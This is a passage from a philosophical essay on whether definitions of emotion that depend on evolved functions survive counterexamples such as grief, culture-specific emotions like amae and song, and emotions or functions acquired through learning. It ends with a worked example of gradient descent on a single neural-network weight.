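In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists for assuming that selection favoured every trait for some purpose. One of their examples was the human chin, which they thought resulted from the way two growing regions of the jaw interact. Selection may have shaped the jaw without favouring a chin. If so, the chin is a *byproduct*, a trait that exists as a side effect of something selection favoured.

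Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term *exaptation* in 1982 for a trait that is now useful in a way it was not selected for, whether or not it was selected for something else. Feathers probably spread because they kept animals warm, and only later helped them to fly. Like the new enzyme that breaks down a poison, an exaptation has its new causal-role function immediately and may acquire a selected-effects function later.

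### A cost of attachment

The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, described how young children separated from their mothers first protest and then despair. A child who stays close to its mother is more likely to survive, so selection would favour distress that makes the child try to get her back.

John Archer's *The Nature of Grief* (1999) built on this idea. According to the argument, as summarised in *An Evolutionary Framework for Understanding Grief* (Nesse 2005), grief is too harmful for selection to have favoured it, but lasting bonds are so valuable that we have them anyway, and selection has not produced the bonds without the grief. Distress and searching can reunite us with someone who is missing, and we respond in the same way when that person is dead, even though reunion is impossible.

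*An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief* (White and Fessler, 2017) explains why people might stay alert for signs of a partner after the partner's death. Bereaved people often briefly mistake a sight or sound for the person they have lost. In one study of elderly widows, 30 per cent reported hearing their dead husband in the first month, 19 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third. Among our ancestors, people who went missing were more often away than dead, and failing to notice a partner's return would usually have done more harm than a false alarm. A good detector would therefore be oversensitive at first and become less sensitive over time.

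If this account is right, grief should depend more on absence and on signs that the missing person might return than on death itself. White and Fessler tested part of this by surveying people whose dog or cat had recently died. Among 164 owners, those who looked at photographs of their pet more often had more of these false recognitions, even after allowing for how attached they had been. In a second survey, of 142 owners, seeing an intact body made no significant difference, but owners who had seen a badly damaged body had fewer false recognitions. These results are correlations, and false recognitions are only one part of grief. A clearer test, which White and Fessler suggest but have not carried out, would compare the spouses of sailors on nuclear submarines, who may be out of contact for long periods, with the spouses of sailors on surface ships.

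Animals react strongly to separation from a living partner. Dashti and Goncalves (2026), in *On the nature of grief*, review experiments on prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. When researchers take away a male's mate, he searches for her scent and becomes more passive under stress. After about four weeks, he can form a new bond. These changes occur without a death, as Archer's account predicts.

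But another of the vole experiments raises a problem for Archer. When researchers blocked the receptors for a stress-related chemical during the separation, the males did not become passive, yet they still preferred their old partner. The bond can therefore exist without at least one of its drawbacks. This makes it harder to defend the claim that the two are inseparable, though it doesn't prove that selection could have separated them, since a drug may do what no likely mutation would.

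Evidence from actual deaths is less clear. Johnson, Talyigás and Carter (2025), in *Macaque mothers' responses to the deaths of their infants*, compared 11 bereaved rhesus macaques with 11 similar females who had no infants. They expected the bereaved mothers to rest more, eat less, groom less and show more signs of stress. Instead, the mothers rested less for two weeks and did not differ on the other measures. The mothers may have been protesting, as separated infants do, or they may not have been grieving at all. The infants had lived for a median of only nine days, so the bonds may have been weak.

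### An adaptation in its own right

Nesse rejects the byproduct account and thinks grief is probably a special kind of sadness that selection shaped to deal with the loss of relatives and other loved ones. He imagines a mother whose child has just drowned. She searches, calls for help and gets her other children out of the water. Later she avoids the place and thinks endlessly about what she could have done. A mother without these tendencies might suffer less, but her other children would be in more danger. People who dread grief also have a reason to protect their relatives, who share many of their genes. Grief could be useful even though it is disabling, since pain is disabling too, but people born unable to feel it usually die young.

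On this account, grief should depend on how closely related we were to the dead person, even among people we were equally close to emotionally. Studies that ask people to report or estimate their grief do find that it is stronger for closer relatives, and strongest for children who are just reaching adulthood, when their expected future reproduction is greatest. But we are usually closest emotionally to our close relatives, and Nesse lists separating the two influences as work still to do. White and Fessler expect the same pattern on the reunion account, because it is worth searching longer for a more valuable partner. These findings therefore do little to decide between the two accounts.

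The trigger for grief might be better evidence. Nesse points out that we can start grieving when we learn that someone died months ago in a distant place, although nothing about their absence has changed. He thinks we feel sadness but not grief when a loved one moves far away for good. Archer could reply that the news of a death only turns an absence we expected to end into one that alarms us.

Nesse also hoped to learn what grief is for by studying people who lack it, just as doctors learned about pain from people who don't feel it. He used interviews from a survey of widowed people, conducted before their loss and again six months after it. Seventeen per cent said they had never felt intense pain or grief, and 13.2 per cent said they had never had painful waves of missing their spouse. Some answers were inconsistent, since 18 of the 35 people who denied ever having such waves also reported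 grief, loneliness or missing their spouse in the past month. Those who reported little grief had had marriages much like other people's and seemed to adapt well. Nesse later wrote, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, that the project "did not answer my question".

The survey counts against the idea that the bereaved need intense grief in order to recover. It provides little evidence for or against Nesse's main hypothesis, that grief benefits surviving relatives, such as the drowned child's brothers and sisters. It also poses some difficulty for Archer's account, because the people who grieved little apparently had normal attachments.

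### A signal to other people

Grief may benefit the griever through the way other people respond to it. In *Grief Functions as an Honest Indicator of Commitment*, Winegard, Reynolds and colleagues (2014) argue that selection shaped human grief as a signal that is hard to fake. Someone who suffers for months over a friend who can no longer do anything for them shows that they form bonds for more than personal gain. This makes them an attractive friend or ally.

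If grief evolved as a signal of commitment, people should trust those who grieve more than those who don't, and grief should be strongest where people choose their partners freely and depend on those partners' commitment. Nesse agrees that observers judge people by their grief, and mentions a man who was convicted of murdering his wife mainly because he had shown so little grief. But people also cry in secret, where no one can see the signal. A defender could answer that grief would be easy to fake if we could switch it off whenever we were alone.

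Evidence from other primates suggests that grief-like responses are older than the signal. Dashti and Goncalves describe 22 wild female baboons who had each lost a close relative. Their stress hormones rose for about a month, and their average number of grooming partners rose from 1.86 to 3.79. But the bereaved females had to approach the others, who did not come to console them. Chimpanzees may be different. After Moni, a zoo chimpanzee, had a stillborn infant, she received more than three times as much affection from others as before, without seeking it. Dashti and Goncalves think that only the human lineage later evolved special displays of grief, such as emotional tears. The signalling account may therefore explain how humans show grief better than it explains why other animals have grief-like responses.

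### What if grief is a byproduct?

The evidence does not rule out selection for grief. But even if Archer is right that grief is a byproduct of attachment, a selected-effects theorist could say that grief inherits attachment's function. The theorist would need to explain why, since byproducts do not generally inherit functions. Selection may have shaped the jaw for chewing, but it does not follow that the chin is for chewing.

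The reply is more convincing if grief *is* the separation response, occurring in a situation where it cannot succeed. Fear of a tree that hides no leopard is still fear, and its function is still to get you to safety. Likewise, grief over a death could have the function of reuniting you with the person who died, although it never will. This treats grief for the dead and longing for someone who is away as the same emotion, which Nesse would deny. It also gives grief a goal that the griever knows is impossible, even if grief is a fitting response to a death.

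Reunion does not obviously explain why grieving people withdraw and lose interest in things. In *Evolutionizing Grief*, White and Fessler (2013) proposed that when reunion is impossible, grief also functions to help us disengage from the lost person and reorient ourselves. If selection favoured grief for that effect, grief is not just a byproduct, and premise 2 is false.

A selected-effects theorist could instead deny premise 1 by saying that grief is a long process made up of several emotions. Grief may include yearning, sadness, guilt, anger and fear, and last for a year or more. White and Fessler also doubt that it is a single phenomenon, and recommend explaining its parts separately. The theorist would then have to find a selected function for each part, but not for the whole process. According to *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief*, Allan Horwitz and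 Jerome Wakefield think that evidence from primates, infants and different cultures shows that sadness is part of our biological design, though its function remains disputed. Also, someone who feels a sudden pang of grief on finding an old letter seems to be having an emotion, not just going through a stage of a process.

Grief could also have begun as a byproduct and gained a function later. The best example is tears, which Darwin thought arose incidentally when screaming infants tightened the muscles around their eyes to protect them. Dashti and Goncalves suggest that tears became a signal once early humans could rely on others in their group for help. If selection then favoured weeping because it brought help, weeping acquired a selected-effects function. But this is a function of weeping, and grief can occur without tears. If grief itself gained a function in this way, then on a selected-effects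 definition our ancestors' grief was not an emotion until it did, even if it felt the same and affected their behaviour in the same way.

Finally, the theorist could say that grief is an emotion in the ordinary sense but not in the scientific one. Adolphs and Andler deliberately start from only some of the things people call emotions, so leaving grief out would not be unusual. But the theorist needs a reason other than grief's lack of a selected function, or no emotion could ever count against the definition. One possible reason is how long grief lasts. But grief fits the emotion primitives well. It outlasts the news that sets it off, comes in degrees, is unpleasant, and affects sleep, appetite and how we treat other people. If voles, baboons and people share much of the response, scientists who study emotion across species would have good reason to include it.

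The most promising of these replies is that grief is the separation response itself. A selected-effects theorist who gives this reply can accept most of what Archer says about grief and keep the definition, so grief is a weaker counterexample than it first appears.

### What grief does for the bereaved

A causal-role theorist can ask what grief does now without first settling how it evolved. In the 2022 book *Grief Worlds*, the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe starts from the point that we live much of our lives assuming particular people will be there. Nesse describes widowed people who set the table for their spouse and then suddenly remember that the spouse is dead. Ratcliffe sees grief as a long process of recognising that such habits, expectations and plans no longer make sense, and of adapting to this.

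Michael Cholbi, in *Grief's Rationality, Backward and Forward* (2016), calls grief our emotional response to the deaths of intimates. In *Grief: A Philosophical Guide* (2021), Cholbi argues that we grieve for people in whom we have invested our "practical identities", the commitments and concerns that make us who we are. Their deaths change our relationships with them, and we can come to know ourselves better by attending to that change. Nesse finds it hard to explain in evolutionary terms why strangers grieved for Princess Diana. Cholbi's account helps explain their grief, because Diana could matter to someone's sense of who they were even if they had never met her.

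In Cummins's terms, the capacity to be explained might be our ability to carry on living after losing someone we had built our life around. Grief would contribute by repeatedly drawing our attention to expectations we need to revise. It would have this role whether it is an adaptation or a byproduct.

But grief has this causal role only if it helps people adjust. Nesse cites growing evidence that how much people think about the dead has little influence on how well they recover, and sees no obvious reason why they could not reorganise their lives with less suffering. The widowed people who reported little grief also managed well. A causal-role theorist could answer that grief is one way of adjusting and that some people have others. The voles do adjust. After four weeks apart, a pattern of gene activity linked to the bond has almost vanished from part of the male's brain, although he still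 prefers his old partner. This does not show whether his distress helps to cause the change, and the same question arises for people.

### Awe at music

Awe at music is a weaker counterexample than grief, even though it seems less useful. In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt suggested that awe began as a response to powerful leaders and later extended to other things, including nature and art. If so, music is a new trigger for an old emotion, like the sterilised cockroach that still disgusts us, and selection need not have favoured awe at music in particular.

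If awe never had a selected function, it would raise the same problem as grief. But a theorist could more easily deny that awe is an emotion in the scientific sense, since Adolphs and Andler are willing to exclude awe at music for reasons unrelated to evolution.

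## Are culture-specific emotions counterexamples to evolutionary definitions?

People grieve in every known society, but anthropologists have also described emotions that seem to occur in only one. If an emotion does occur in only one society, and children acquire it by growing up there, genes for it are unlikely to have spread because of what the emotion did. Such emotions may therefore lack an evolved function even if grief has one.

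### Five states and how we know about them

The psychiatrist Takeo Doi made the Japanese word *amae* famous in *The Anatomy of Dependence*, published in Japan in 1971. Someone feels amae when they rely on another person's affection and expect that person to indulge them. Doi's model is a baby's feeling towards its mother, but adults feel it too, towards a spouse, a friend or a boss. They make small, unreasonable requests, and the other person, by giving in, shows that the bond is secure.

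Doi drew his evidence from patients, Japanese vocabulary and his own bewilderment in America. One patient's mother, a British woman raised in Japan, was describing her child in English but switched to Japanese to say that the child had shown little amae, because she knew no way to say it in English. This is good evidence about the word, but it does not show that only the Japanese have the feeling, and Doi did not believe they were the only ones. In 2006 the psychologists Yu Niiya, Phoebe Ellsworth and Susumu Yamaguchi asked Japanese and American students to imagine a friend making an unreasonable request. Both groups felt better when the friend asked them than when the friend asked somebody else.

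In the late 1970s, Catherine Lutz lived on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll of about 430 people, and she described the islanders' emotions in *Unnatural Emotions* (1988). *Fago* combines what English speakers would call compassion, love and sadness. People feel it when someone is ill, in need, leaving or dead, and it moves them to feed and look after others. *Song* is justified anger at someone who has broken a rule, for instance by not sharing food. A person who is *song* does not hit the offender but may scold, sulk or refuse to eat. The offender should then become afraid and make amends. Lutz learned the language and listened to everyday conversation, so she has good evidence of how the islanders use these words. She chose to study emotion as part of social life, and tells us much less about what happens in the body of someone who is *song*.

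Michelle Rosaldo's *Knowledge and Passion* (1980) is about the Ilongot of the northern Philippines, whose word *liget* covers anger, energy and passion. Insults and other people's success provoke liget. It makes people work hard in their gardens, and it used to drive young men to cut off a victim's head. Headhunting was dying out when Rosaldo did her fieldwork, so she relied heavily on what people remembered. Her husband, the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo, later wrote that older men had told him rage in grief made them want to kill. He understood this only after Michelle died in a fall in 1981 and he felt that kind of rage himself.

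Among the Gururumba of highland New Guinea, a man occasionally becomes "a wild pig", running about, attacking bystanders and stealing things, mostly of little value. After some days he may disappear into the forest and come back calm. Philip Newman, who described this in 1964, reported that it happened to men aged about 25 to 35, when marriage brings heavy debts. The Gururumba blame a ghost's bite, and afterwards they press the man less hard to repay what he owes. This is the weakest evidence of the four, because Newman relied mainly on one episode that he saw, and L. L. Langness interpreted similar outbursts among a nearby people as a psychiatric disorder.

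Beatty argues in *Anthropology and emotion* that ethnographic summaries capture emotions badly and that studies of words and talk tend to miss what matters to the people concerned. Philosophers often know culture-specific emotions only from one-line translations, which may conflict. Eickers and Prinz (2026), in *Social Construction of Emotions 3.0*, call amae a pleasurable feeling of indulgent dependency, whereas Kurth describes it as what someone feels when they need another person's love, which sounds like lacking something rather than having it.

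### What people call their emotions

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) compared 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages by looking for words that cover two concepts. Persian, for example, has one word for grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for grief and anxiety. The researchers used these overlaps to work out which emotions each of 20 language families groups together.

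They then scored how well each pair of families agreed. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average score was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. When they kept only the comparisons with more agreement than expected by chance, the averages were still only 0.22 and 0.41.

However, nearly all the families separated emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body, so the groupings were not arbitrary. There were exceptions, such as some Austronesian languages that use one word for both pity and love, much as Ifaluk's language, which belongs to the same family, uses *fago*.

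These results show that dictionaries make emotion words look more alike than they are, but people's emotions may still differ less than their words do. English speakers say they "love" both their children and ice cream without confusing the two states, and a Persian speaker may likewise be able to tell grief from regret. Much of what linguists know about small languages comes from translated word lists, which are especially unreliable for emotions. Jackson and colleagues accept that language may be an imprecise measure of experience, and suggest only that experience might vary too.

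In *The cultural evolution of emotion*, Lindquist et al. (2022) report that only 22 per cent of languages have a word roughly equivalent to "fear". They think this figure is probably too low, because dictionaries of small languages are incomplete. Even if it were accurate, it would not show that speakers of the other 78 per cent are never afraid, unless having an emotion requires having a concept of it.

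### Emotions that need a shared concept

Constructionists think culture-specific emotions are counterexamples to evolutionary definitions. In *Emotions Are Real*, Barrett proposes that physical changes, such as freezing or a racing heart, become an emotion when they take on functions that they could not perform by their physical nature alone. This requires shared concepts. For example, the only physical effect of refusing a meal is hunger, but on Ifaluk, where everyone understands *song* (justified anger), it can also make a neighbour apologise.

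Lindquist and her co-authors argue that selection gave us ways to regulate our bodies, to form categories and to learn from others, but probably not a set of ready-made emotions. They regard categories such as anger and fear as cultural artefacts. On this view, *song* and *amae* are not exceptions, because fear has no genetic adaptation of its own either.

The psychologist Batja Mesquita, in *Between Us* (2022), contrasts the Western idea of emotions as states inside a person with the idea, common elsewhere, that they happen between people. Parents teach children the emotions their society values. According to Naked Capitalism's *Book Review* (2022), Mesquita brought up her son in America to feel pride in his achievements. She compares him with Didi, a Taiwanese toddler whose mother made him feel ashamed after he tried to touch a researcher's camcorder. Mesquita thinks each child was learning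 what he would need as an adult. But this is evidence only that upbringing changes how often people feel pride and shame, and about what. A critic could accept this and still think both emotions evolved.

Eickers and Prinz are constructionists too, but they deny that an emotion needs a label. People can be angry without realising it, and they can mislabel what they feel. Barrett once took a fluttering stomach for romantic interest when she was coming down with flu. She argues that no bodily response can determine which emotion someone has, because each emotion occurs with many responses. Eickers and Prinz reply that there are many ways to swim, and each counts as swimming whether or not the swimmer has the concept of swimming. If they are right, an American could feel amae without having heard of it, and the experiment with the students gives some reason to think that Americans do.

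### Local forms of evolved emotions

If all five states are emotions and natural selection never favoured any of them for its effects, then a definition that requires every emotion to have a function from natural selection is false. One reply is that the five are only local forms of emotions that did evolve. Eickers and Prinz distinguish emotions that a society creates from widespread emotions that it "tunes", such as anger, which is aggressive in some groups and sullen in others.

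Song looks like anger shaped by learning. The islanders have learned what to be angry about and how to show it, just as a rat can learn to fear a tone. Learning could also have shaped fago from whatever makes us care for our relatives, and amae from a child's attachment. Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from people who described the supposed exceptions. Doi used a baby as his model of amae, and Renato Rosaldo came to recognise Ilongot rage in himself.

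Calling such states blends of simpler emotions is less convincing. Griffiths points out that the situations that provoke moral indignation and sexual jealousy differ in more than how much anger and loss they involve. Song, similarly, requires an understanding of the island's rules. Griffiths discusses an analogy from Jesse Prinz that allows for this. It compares a complex emotion to a cocktail, in which the liquor is a basic emotion and the other ingredients are not emotions. Song might be anger mixed with a belief that someone has broken a rule. A selected-effects definition would then explain what makes song a kind of anger, but not what distinguishes it from other kinds.

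This reply also needs a way to identify the original emotion. According to Kurth, the Yankunytjatjara of central Australia have three words related to "anger", each narrower than the English word, and even together they do not cover its full meaning. English "anger" may itself be a local form. A theorist who thinks anger evolved must therefore identify the evolved state by something other than the English word, perhaps by the behaviour and brain circuits that people share with other animals.

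### Social roles and pretences

Being a wild pig does not look like a local form of a more widespread emotion. James Averill, who discussed the case in 1980, thinks that most emotions are social roles that people take on for a while. In *The Social Construction of Emotion*, Averill (2017) explains that such a role comes with privileges, restrictions and obligations. Anger can reduce a charge of murder to manslaughter, but not if the killing was too cruel, and an angry person who does nothing about the wrong may seem insincere. People must also regard the emotion as something that happens to them, or it would not excuse what they do. The wild pig fits this account well, because the man is allowed to steal and attack people only if he is of the right age, and people blame the ghost for what he does.

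In his 1997 book, Griffiths tentatively called such cases "socially sustained pretences". His other example is a man who loses his job and goes on a killing spree. Griffiths thinks the man may be out of control and still be following a script he absorbed from news and fiction. On this view, the wild pig differs so much from a basic emotion such as fear that we can learn nothing from it about how to define fear.

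A selected-effects theorist can use this reply, but only to defend a definition of some emotions, not of emotion in general. Griffiths denies that all emotions are of one kind, but he does not deny that these states are emotions. He also does not seem to have meant that there are exactly three kinds. In *Emotions and Natural Kinds*, on The Brains Blog, Scarantino doubts that Griffiths intended to treat socially sustained emotions as a third natural kind beside the basic and complex ones.

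It is also hard to say how many emotions are pretences. In *Emotions in the Wild*, Griffiths and Scarantino (2008) describe studies of bowlers, who rarely smile after a strike while facing away from their friends but often smile at them after knocking down only a few pins. Cockerels of one breed make a fuss over a good piece of food only when hens are nearby. Griffiths and Scarantino conclude that simple mechanisms can make an emotion depend on its audience without making it a mere pretence. Averill once distinguished grief, as a biological reaction, from mourning, as a social one, but dropped the distinction because customary mourning can feel just as compelling to the bereaved. Following social rules is therefore not enough to put *song* in the same category as the wild pig.

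### Selection by culture

A defender of selected effects could instead accept that some of these emotions are new and say that culture selected them. Scarantino's definition allows for this, and Millikan counts customs among the things with proper functions. The defender would then keep the selected-effects definition but give up the idea that an emotion's function must come from the selection of genes. They would also have to reject the second premise of the historical obstacle, that only biological evolution can give a state the function required for fear.

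An emotion does not have a selected function just because it is cultural. Cultural selection requires:

- *variants*, so that people respond to the same situation in different ways
- *copying*, so that people acquire one of these responses from others
- *a benefit that explains the copying*, so that the response spreads or persists because of something it does.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Lindquist and her co-authors list several ways emotion categories can spread, and some involve no such benefit. For example, people may copy the majority or people with prestige. Jackson and colleagues found that neighboring language families group emotions slightly more alike. This suggests that people borrow or inherit ways of thinking about emotions, but not that they do so because those ways are useful.

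Song probably meets the first two conditions. The people of Ifaluk distinguish it from other kinds of anger, which they disapprove of, such as the irritability of someone who is ill. They also teach it. When Lutz smiled at a little girl who was showing off, a woman told Lutz to stop smiling, because the girl would think Lutz was not song.

Song also seems useful because it gets offenders to make amends without a fight on a small atoll where people depend on one another for food. But Lutz observed what song does now, not why earlier generations kept teaching it. If they kept it because families that used it got their share of food, its function is to make people share. If chiefs preserved it because it made others obey, its function is to uphold rank. If children copied their parents regardless of the results, it has no selected function. It would help to know whether song declined on similar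 islands when people no longer needed to share food, but a decline could have other causes.

Even if culture did select song, this took time. A selected-effects definition therefore implies that the first islanders who responded in this way did not yet feel song, and it has the same implication for grief if grief gained its function late. On Barrett's view, those islanders did feel song, provided that they shared the concept.

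## Can learning or training give an emotion its function and its content?

A culture might need generations to give *song* a selected function, but a person can learn to fear something in an afternoon. If learning can confer functions, some emotions may get part of their function from the individual's own past, and training might do something similar for an AI system. On many theories, the function would also help determine the emotion's content, or what it is about.

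### What makes fear about danger?

When you meet a bear, an image of it forms on your retinas, your heart races, and your brain registers the change. Your fear is linked to all of these, but we say that you are afraid of the bear, or that your fear is about danger, not that you are afraid of your heartbeat.

Correlation alone cannot explain why fear is about danger, because fear goes with a racing heart at least as reliably as it goes with danger. It also cannot explain how fear can be mistaken. Harmless shadows sometimes frighten people, so if fear were about whatever sets it off, it would be about "danger or certain shadows", and fearing a shadow would never be a mistake.

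Dretske held that a state represents only what it has the function of indicating, the principle behind his verdict on the replica car's fuel gauge. The needle of an ordinary gauge moves with the current in a wire as well as with the fuel level, but its function is to indicate the fuel level, so if the wire breaks, the needle misrepresents the fuel level. Engineers give the gauge this function, and Dretske thought that learning could give states in animals their functions.

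Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Because eating them is rewarding, the bird's brain connects that state to pecking. The connection forms partly because the state correlates with red pellets, and from then on the bird uses the state as a sign of them. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets. Other defenders of teleosemantics rely on evolution as well as learning.

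Jesse Prinz applied Dretske's idea to emotions in the 2004 book *Gut Reactions*. Prinz agrees with William James that an emotion is a perception of changes in one's body. This seems to imply that fear is about a racing heart. To avoid that conclusion, Prinz distinguishes what an emotion registers from what it represents. Fear registers a racing heart and tense muscles, but it represents danger, because its function is to detect danger. Sadness registers other bodily changes and represents loss. A smoke alarm similarly responds to particles in the air, but people install it to warn them of fire.

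On Prinz's account, we are born with a few triggers for each emotion, and experience adds more. Each emotion has a mental file of its triggers, which Prinz calls a calibration file. A new entry in the file for fear does not change what fear represents, as long as the file as a whole still serves to detect danger. But a new file can create a new emotion. Guilt, for example, may be a form of sadness whose triggers all involve having harmed someone.

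### Learning to fear a chime

Suppose Maya is in a lift that chimes and then drops two floors before the brakes catch. From then on, her heart races whenever she hears a similar chime. A department store near her home plays one before its announcements, and it frightens her.

On Prinz's account, the chime is only a new trigger for Maya's fear. Her fear in the store still represents danger, as it did in the lift, so it is mistaken because there is no danger in the store.

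But it is less obvious how the link between the chime and her fear could have a function. Her ancestors never heard a lift chime, so natural selection did not favour this particular link. Nor did Maya acquire it by trying things out and keeping what worked. Garson and Papineau point out in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that classical conditioning (learning by association) connects neurons that fire together, whether or not the connection does any good.

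They think such a connection has a *derived* function, a notion they take from Millikan. Selection gave the chameleon a mechanism for matching its skin to its background. If a chameleon sits on something yellow, its skin has the derived function of hiding it against that shade, even if none of its ancestors ever encountered that shade. Similarly, selection gave us a mechanism for forming connections that match the regularities around us. On this view, Maya's new connection represents that a fall will follow the chime, which is false in the store and nearly always false in lifts too.

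Suppose that Maya starts to walk out of the store whenever it chimes. Leaving calms her, so the next time she leaves sooner. This is operant conditioning, in which an action becomes more frequent because of its results. Her habit persists because of its effect, so a theorist who counts learning as selection can give it a selected function of its own. But that effect was relief, and leaving the store never saved her from anything. The habit's function would therefore be to end her fear, while the function of the fear itself is to get her to safety.

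Garson and Papineau describe a similar split in addiction. Dopamine normally strengthens the connections behind behaviour that has brought an unexpected reward. Cocaine releases dopamine directly, and so strengthens whatever behaviour led to taking it. They call this a "rogue" selection mechanism, and think it natural to say that the resulting behaviour has the function of getting cocaine, although nothing evolved for that purpose. Some philosophers object to a theory that lets functions conflict in this way, but Garson considers the conflict an interesting result. If he is right, learning can give a creature's habits functions that have little to do with danger, even if its fear evolved to deal with danger.

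### Do emotions represent danger at all?

Prinz assumes that fear represents something as dangerous. In *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones ask what would justify this assumption. A child who fears a monster under the bed may be representing the monster, but it is a further claim that the fear also attributes a property to the monster, such as being dangerous.

They set a demanding standard for representation. A structure inside the creature must carry the content, and it must be accurate or inaccurate regardless of how anyone interprets it. A red flag fails this test because it stands for danger only because people treat it that way. To show that an emotion passes, we must show that explanations of the creature's behavior are worse if they leave out representation.

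Schroeter and colleagues use the example of a bacterium that contains tiny magnetic structures. These line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer the bacterium down towards the oxygen-poor water it needs to survive. We could say that the structures represent north, or oxygen-poor water, or safety. But once we have explained how the field turns the structures, how this turns the bacterium and how its tail-like flagella push it along, representation seems to add nothing to the explanation. Schroeter and colleagues take the lack of serious scientific dispute about which content is right as a sign of this.

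This is a problem for teleosemantics, because selection favoured the bacterium's response to magnetic fields. If the response represents nothing, a history of selection is not enough to give a response content. It may also seem that we can explain Maya's behaviour without mentioning danger. The chime activates a connection in her brain, stress hormones enter her blood, and she heads for the exit.

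However, fear responds to far more things than the bacterium does. Bears, guns and cliff edges do not look alike, and it is hard to explain why one state responds to all of them without mentioning danger. Learning strengthens this point. If Maya stayed in the store and nothing happened, the chime would probably frighten her less over time, so her triggers would match real dangers more closely. A sceptic can answer that learning explains how she came to have these triggers, while the mechanism still explains everything that happens when she hears one. Richmond used the same distinction to argue that cognitive scientists do not need history to explain how someone remembers or navigates.

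Another possibility is that danger is part of the *way* fear represents its object. Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, calls this the attitude view. On this view, when you are angry with someone, you represent just that person, but in a special way, as having wronged you. Grzankowski finds the main arguments on both sides inconclusive and thinks empirical evidence could decide between the two sides.

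Scarantino and Prinz bring function into the definition of emotion partly to explain what emotions are about. They lose that reason if emotions do not represent values. But fear could still have the function of getting us to safety, just as a heart has a function without representing anything. So we still need to know whether learning can confer functions, whatever we decide about content.

### Selection without copying

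Traditional selected-effects theories apply only to things that reproduce or are copied. Neurons do not reproduce, so a connection between two of them cannot get a function under these theories.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of copying. He defines a trait's function as whatever it did that contributed to its differential reproduction or *differential retention* in a population. Differential retention means that some members of the population last longer than others because of what they do.

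Garson and Papineau imagine a rat in a new place, where red objects are edible and blue ones are not. One neuron in the rat's brain responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers eating. The rat gets food only when it bites something red, so its brain keeps the connection from the red neuron and eliminates the other one. The surviving connection has the function of causing the rat to eat, because that is why it was kept. On the usual version of teleosemantics, its activity also represents that there is something edible. Neander would say that it represents something red.

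Garson's main argument is that retention does everything for a theory of function that copying does. Retention explains why the connection is still there. It also allows for malfunction, since the connection could later stop triggering the third neuron and still have the function of doing so.

The philosopher Justine Kingsbury had already argued against this kind of view in *Learning and Selection* (2008). When waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach, the hard rocks remain because they are hard, but resisting the waves is not the function of their hardness. Kingsbury calls this mere sorting. Selection also needs repeated cycles of copying, in which successful items leave more descendants.

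By this standard, some learning may be selection. When a pigeon gets food by pecking a button, it pecks the button more often, and we can perhaps treat later pecks as descendants of earlier ones. A gardener's trial and error is harder to classify. Suppose she tries various ways of growing tomatoes, improves on the ones that work and finally settles on one. That method has survived, but it no longer produces new versions of itself, so it is not clear what is reproducing. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France has learned something without any selection.

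People acquire many fears in this last way. A child whose father tells her that a certain mushroom is deadly may fear it from then on. She did not try out several reactions to the mushroom and keep the one that worked, so even Garson's broader notion of selection does not obviously apply. If her new fear has a function, that function probably comes from the evolved mechanisms that let her learn from other people.

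Garson agrees that the rocks' hardness has no function. His original explanation was that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion does not affect another's. Critics then proposed rocks that do wear each other down, such as rocks in a tumbling machine. Garson now requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects through their use of shared resources, as animals do when they drink from the same pool. The tumbling rocks do not meet this requirement, because they damage each other without using shared resources.

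Brandon Conley, one of these critics, thinks it would be simpler to keep the requirement of copying and let Millikan's derived functions deal with learning. Garson replies that requiring copying does not exclude every unwanted case either. If a machine duplicates any ball bearing that falls into a gap, and smooth ones fall in more often, smoothness will spread through copying even though it has no function. But Roloff points out in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson concedes derived functions might be able to deal with learning.

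This dispute makes little difference for Maya and the rat. Their ways of learning evolved, so what they learn can have a derived function even if learning is not selection. The dispute matters more for AI systems because people designed their training procedures, so any derived functions would have to come from the designers' purposes rather than from evolution.

### Training a single weight

A neural network computes its outputs using adjustable numbers called *weights*, and training changes these numbers. The smallest possible example has one weight, *w*, which the network multiplies by its input *x* to make a prediction. Suppose the input is 1 and the correct answer, or target, is also 1. A common measure of error, called the *loss*, is half the square of the difference between prediction and target:

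L = ½(*wx* − 1)²

With an input of 1, the slope of the loss, which is the rate at which it changes as the weight increases, is *w* − 1. *Gradient descent* moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount equal to the slope times a chosen step size. If the step size is 0.5, the rule is:

new *w* = *w* − 0.5(*w* − 1)

Suppose the weight starts at 0.2.

| Step | Weight | Loss | Slope |
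|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.08 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.02 | −0.2 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 1, so the next weight is 0.9.

Some writers would call training a form of selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts a common form of gradient descent as cumulative selection, in which improvements build on earlier improvements. It considers the objection that the changes are not random, because the slope determines their direction, but replies that including such biased search "seems to do little harm". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* says that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss.

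But in the example, gradient descent never tried alternative weights and rejected the worse ones. A procedure that did choose between variants might try 0.1 and 0.3, find that they give losses of 0.405 and 0.245, keep 0.3 and discard 0.1. If it continued in steps of 0.1, it would reach 1 in eight rounds in total and discard one variant in each.

The two kinds of procedure can nevertheless produce almost the same results. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) compares gradient descent with a process that randomly changes a network's weights and accepts or rejects each change according to its effect on the loss. In a network with 90 weights, the average path of many such runs closely matched that of gradient descent, and the match was closer when the random changes were smaller.

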